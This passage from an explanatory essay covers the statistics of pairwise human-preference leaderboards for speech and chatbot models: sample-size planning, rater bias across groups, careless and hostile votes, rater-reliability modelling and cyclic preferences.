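Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, then using it in the sample-size formula. In Lee's example, raters prefer one model in 56% of 50 judgments, so the margin is 0.06 and the formula gives about 731 judgments. But the 95% interval for that rate runs from 42% to 70%. A true rate of 70% would require only 66 judgments, while no number would be enough at 50%. A small pilot can identify clearly different pairs but can't measure a near-tie. For close pairs, it is safer to plan around the smallest difference that matters and use the pilot mainly to estimate how much raters and prompts vary.

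Suppose a company wants to rank three Tamil voices, A, B and C, but doesn't care which of two voices is better if the preference rate is between 45% and 55%. All the numbers here are invented. In a pilot, ten raters compare all three pairs on the same 20 sentences, making 600 judgments. Raters prefer A to B 66% of the time, A to C 67% of the time and B to C 51% of the time.

The pilot also gives the variance components. For B and C, each rater's average preference is based on 20 votes, so the variance of these averages is the rater variance plus 1/20 of the residual variance. If the averages have a variance of 0.021 and the residual variance is 0.22, the rater variance is 0.021 − 0.011 = 0.010. Each sentence's average is based on ten votes, so if those averages have a variance of 0.042, the sentence variance is 0.042 − 0.022 = 0.020.

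With these components, each pilot result has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A is therefore ahead of both B and C, but the order of B and C is unknown. The planner needs a design that would usually detect a 55% preference between them.

A simulation can test each candidate design:

1. Draw a new set of raters and sentences, giving each a random preference for B or C with the estimated variance.
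2. Add these preferences to a true rate of 55% to get the probability of each vote, and generate the votes.
3. Analyse the votes exactly as the real study will, including the Bradley–Terry fit, the treatment of ties and the intervals.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the study correctly puts B ahead.

For a single pair and a simple test, the variance formula gives nearly the same answer without a simulation.

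| Sentences | Raters | Judgments of B and C | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 55% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.033 | 32% |
| 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.023 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.015 | 91% |

The sample-size formula gives 1,051 independent judgments. When judgments share raters and sentences, 2,000 judgments from 100 raters are enough, but 10,000 from 20 raters are not. The company could add just 300 judgments for each pair that includes A, because those differences are large. Each of the 100 raters would then make 26 judgments in total.

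Ten pilot raters give only a rough estimate of the rater variance, so the planner should also try a higher value. If the variance is 0.02, the chance of detecting a 55% preference with 100 raters falls to 79%. Using 200 raters, each making half as many judgments, would restore it to about 91%.

The main study may still not separate B from C. If raters again prefer B 51% of the time, the interval runs from about 48% to 54%. The company should then give both voices a rank interval of 2–3. It can also rule out a preference as large as 55% in either direction, so it can choose between them on price.

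## What a stable ranking does not show

A ranking is stable if repeating the study with the same design gives the same order of systems. It can still be invalid, meaning that it differs from the order the intended users would choose for the intended use. Adding raters, prompts and judgments makes a ranking more stable by reducing random error, but it doesn't reduce bias, the error that recurs in every repeat because of how researchers recruit raters or choose prompts.

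In an invented example, younger listeners prefer voice A to voice B 60% of the time, and older listeners prefer it 35% of the time. Half of a product's users are younger and half are older, so overall they prefer A in 47.5% of comparisons, and B should rank first. A study that recruits online gets 80% younger raters, so the expected preference for A is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%, which puts A first.

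| Independent judgments | Chance of the wrong order with 80% younger raters | Chance of the wrong order with 50% younger raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 31% |
| 400 | 97.7% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 99.997% | 2.3% |

As the unrepresentative study grows, it becomes more stable and more reliably wrong. With 1,600 judgments, nearly every repeat would confirm the mistake.

If the researchers recorded each rater's age, they can correct the result by weighting the two age groups equally. The expected rate returns to 47.5%, but the standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points because only 320 of the 1,600 judgments come from older listeners. Reweighting can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. It also can't produce one ranking that suits everyone, since A would still serve younger listeners better.

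### Rankings from different groups of raters

Model rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity in a study by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and choose the better one. They ranked 28 models, then reweighted the results to match census data. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 or over.

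Some of this movement must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect age, political and ethnic groups to a similar degree, so much of the extra movement by age is probably real. Only 6% of the raters in the Indian speech study were over 40. If age affects preferences for voices as much as it does for chatbots, repeating the study with the same recruitment could reproduce the leaderboard without showing what older listeners prefer.

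The choice of raters doesn't always change the ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the judgments of experts and crowd workers on six language models. On 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models identically. The disagreements mostly cancelled out, so switching groups typically changed a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points.

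Jha warns that larger leaderboards would be less robust, and estimates that switching groups would change the order of six models 28% of the time, ten models 86% of the time and twenty models almost always. These figures are rough. The 28% assumes equal gaps between the six models, but the closest two were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. Using the real gaps raises the 28% to about 60%. A bootstrap of the real comparisons also gave 28%, but the match looks like a coincidence. The general warning still holds, because fitting more models into the same range leaves smaller gaps between them.

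Claims of the largest differences between groups need more caution. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from Arena on 52 models in 116 languages. In separate rankings for each language family, the top five models moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok 4, one of those five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic.

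However, the researchers ranked the models for any group with at least 50 votes, only about two per model. They also tested each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it. In one small group, raters had compared Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 with an experimental Nova model, but had never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted scores still ranked all four. A fairer test would hold back some of each language's votes for testing and compare the results with those from random groups of the same size.

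Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out against opposing votes on the same pair of models. This doesn't show that the voters belong to conflicting groups. If every voter preferred the better model 64% of the time, the 36% of votes against it would cancel another 36% in its favour, for the same total of 72%.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) asks whether the models at the top of a ranking leave a sizeable group of users poorly served, and calls the relevant property "local stability". A ranking could lack local stability even if every repeat of the study produced exactly the same ranking.

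### Languages, domains and types of text

The speech leaderboard averages over rankings that differ by type of text as well as by language. Code-mixed sentences include English words in Indian-language text. Normalized sentences spell out numbers and formulas, while symbolic sentences leave them as digits and symbols, so the system has to convert them to spoken words.

| System | Code-mixed | Normalized | Symbolic |
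|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1135 ± 3 | 1120 ± 3 | 1144 ± 5 |
| Eleven Labs v3 | 1054 ± 3 | 1059 ± 3 | 1044 ± 5 |
| Sonic 3 | 1055 ± 3 | 1050 ± 3 | 1049 ± 6 |
| Bulbul v3 Beta | 1031 ± 3 | 1013 ± 3 | 1048 ± 5 |
| Speech 2.8 HD | 983 ± 7 | 1011 ± 6 | 958 ± 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini TTS | 951 ± 5 | 935 ± 5 | 971 ± 8 |
| Indic F5 | 813 ± 4 | 850 ± 4 | 785 ± 6 |

Eleven Labs is 34 points ahead of Bulbul on the overall leaderboard. Its lead is 47 points on normalized text, but on symbolic text Bulbul is 4 points ahead, so a company whose product reads out account balances could reasonably treat the two as equal. The symbolic-text ranking has a Spearman's rho of only 0.857 with the full leaderboard, well below the study's target of 0.95. Near-ties cause some of that disagreement, but collecting more judgments on the full mix of sentences would not remove the real differences between text types.

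Anand and colleagues write that Gemini ranks first in all 16 domains, but later in the same paragraph they put Speech 2.8 HD first in the stress-test category. Both statements could be true if the stress test is not one of the 16 domains, or if the two systems share first place because their intervals overlap. Anand and colleagues don't say which explanation is right. Evidence for Speech 2.8 HD in any one category is also limited. Its 7,834 comparisons average fewer than 500 per domain, and that many independent votes give a margin of error of about 30 points.

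A ranking for a subgroup therefore needs a sample large enough for that subgroup. The speech study has roughly 114,000 comparisons, but its ten languages and 16 domains make 160 combinations, with an average of about 710 comparisons each. A typical language has five or six systems, which form about 12 pairs, so each pair gets around 60 comparisons within a combination. That is nearly enough to detect a 70% preference reliably but far too few to detect a 60% preference.

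A statistical model can make rankings for small groups less erratic by sharing information between groups. Petrova and colleagues gave each chatbot one overall score plus adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, and their model keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. This can also hide a real difference when a group has too few judgments to establish it.

A ranking also depends on what raters are asked. In the same chatbot study, Grok 3 ranked second for performing tasks but eighth for communication style. Raters called 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner, so a clear overall ranking is weak evidence of which chatbot people find most trustworthy. Raters of the speech systems heard recordings made with each system's recommended default voice and without streaming, so the leaderboard doesn't show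 which system responds fastest in a live phone call.

### Careless and hostile votes

Careless voters who choose at random mostly add noise. Suppose attentive raters prefer the better system at a rate of ½ + δ and a share c of the votes are coin flips. The observed rate is then

(1 − c)(½ + δ) + c × ½ = ½ + (1 − c)δ

If a fraction c of votes are random, the better system stays ahead on average, but its margin is multiplied by 1 − c. The number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². A study needs 23% more judgments if 10% of votes are random, and about twice as many if 30% are.

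A hostile voter who always backs one system creates bias instead. If such voters cast a share h of the votes on a pair, their system's observed win rate rises from p to (1 − h)p + h. When two speech systems are 28 points apart, people prefer the weaker one 46% of the time. If 10% of the votes were hostile, the weaker system would get 51.4% and move ahead. Collecting more honest votes would help only if it reduced the hostile share.

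In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested both kinds of poor-quality vote using about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models. They replaced some of the votes and recalculated the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | Rank with 10% random votes | Rank with 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
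| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one of the three models up five places and another down five, while hostile votes moved all three up. The paper reports Llama-2-13b-chat's gain from hostile votes as nine places, although the ranks it gives are 11 apart. The movements from random votes look like noise in a crowded part of the leaderboard, since Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. The results cover only three models, which together appear in less than 10% of the votes, so they don't show how far a typical model would move.

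An attacker has to recognize the favoured model's answers to cast hostile votes on an anonymous site. Zhao, Rush and Goyal did this by checking how often the words in an answer were ones the model was likely to generate. The method recognized at least 91% of the target model's answers and rejected at least 86% of the others. They also got past the live site's bot detection with automated queries, but voted only for ties to avoid distorting the leaderboard.

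An attacker who can choose which votes to change needs far fewer changes to alter a ranking than random changes would require. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change first place, while thirty randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall order. The top two models in those data were nearly tied, as the earlier tests with dropped votes also showed. Across several datasets, moving one model so far above another that their intervals did not overlap took on average about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their scores.

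*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends verifying voters' identities, limiting how often they can vote and improving detection of malicious activity. Hostile votes are less of a concern when researchers recruit and screen their raters, as Anand and colleagues did, than on a site where anyone can vote.

### Models of rater reliability

Instead of removing unreliable raters, an analyst can estimate how much to trust each one. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater r a reliability qᵣ between 0 and 1 and assume that

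P(r prefers i to j) = qᵣ × πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) + (1 − qᵣ) × ½

A rater with a reliability of 0.8 makes an informed judgment 80% of the time and flips a coin the other 20%. The reliabilities and the systems' strengths depend on each other, so the method, called BBQ, estimates them in turn:

1. Use the current estimates to calculate the probability that each vote was informed.
2. Set each rater's reliability to roughly the average of those probabilities for that rater's votes.
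3. Refit the systems' strengths, giving each vote a weight equal to its probability of being informed.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Suppose the current strengths imply a 90% chance that an informed rater prefers A to B. If a rater with a reliability of 0.8 votes for A, the probability that the vote was informed is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 88%. If the rater votes for B, that probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10) = 44%. The unexpected vote for B therefore gets half the weight of a vote for A and lowers the rater's estimated reliability.

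Aczel and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of 28 image-compression systems. Only some of the raters had passed checks of their eyesight and screens. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top system matched the top system on an official competition leaderboard.

| Raters | Correct first place, standard method | Correct first place, BBQ | Kendall's tau, standard method | Kendall's tau, BBQ |
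|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% | 0.837 | 0.843 |
| All | 75.3% | 99.3% | 0.921 | 0.921 |

BBQ greatly improved the choice of the best system when the data included unscreened raters, but it hardly changed the agreement of the overall ranking. Screening raters helped more than modelling, since the standard method with screened raters was far more accurate than BBQ with unscreened ones. The paper discloses that two of its three authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the data collection.

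The main objection is that the method may treat raters with unusual tastes as careless. Raters who agreed more with the final ranking received higher reliability estimates, with a correlation of 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones. The researchers present this as a sign that the method works, but it would also happen if some careful raters had different preferences from the majority.

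Suppose 70 raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and 30 prefer B 75% of the time. The average preference for A is 60%. Given enough votes from each rater, BBQ would treat the 30 dissenters as if they were voting at random and estimate the preference for A at 75% or more. Ignoring those 30 raters would make the ranking look more certain. In the image study, some of the unscreened raters agreed with the majority less than half the time. Random voting can't easily explain such consistent disagreement, which could reflect misunderstood instructions or opposite tastes.

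Low agreement alone doesn't show whether raters are unreliable or just have different tastes. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit, the students agreed only slightly more than chance on most measures. Tasks that don't depend on taste, such as the speech study's screening test with a degraded recording, are a safer way to judge reliability. Repeating a few comparisons also helps, because someone with unusual tastes should usually make the same choice twice.

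### Cyclic preferences

Even careful raters can produce preferences that no leaderboard can represent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) discusses the Condorcet paradox, in which each person's preferences are consistent but the majority's are not. Suppose three people rank three options, from best to worst, as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

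If raters with these preferences compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the systems equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is two to one. More judgments would make the scores more precise but would not correct the predictions.

If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted order depends on the schedule. With 300 comparisons of A and B and 100 of each other pair, A comes first, C second and B third, with gaps of about 33 points. A ranks above C even though two-thirds of raters prefer C. If C and A get the 300 comparisons instead, C comes first and A last. Either order would be stable across repeats of the study with the same schedule. A study that chooses its pairs adaptively should therefore check for cycles.

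One check uses the fact that score differences around any triangle must add up to zero:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

In the example, each observed preference has log-odds of ln 2 = 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08 instead. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, use this idea in tests that measure how far each pair's direct results depart from the difference between its fitted scores. The tests can detect a cycle only if the study compared every pair in it. If raters never compare C with A, scores can fit the other two results perfectly. Singh and Davidov designed the tests mainly for measured differences, such as winning margins in sport, and found persistent cycles among American basketball teams.

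Cycles seem to matter less for chatbots. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among low-ranked models in 33,000 early Chatbot Arena conversations. Its rankings otherwise mostly agreed with the site's Elo ratings. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, although the votes violated stricter assumptions about consistency.

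*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Statistical models that allow cyclic preferences predicted unseen votes almost no better than a model that gives each chatbot one score. But the standard scores underestimated how decisively voters choose between related chatbots. For two versions of the same chatbot, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, so a predicted preference of 70% corresponds to an actual preference of 76%. Correcting this barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.9999).

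The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often people will prefer a new version to the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, predictions based on matchups with other chatbots were off by about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes they used. About 260 direct comparisons of the two versions gave an estimate within 3 points. By the square-root rule, about 400 would match the indirect method, and more would be more accurate.
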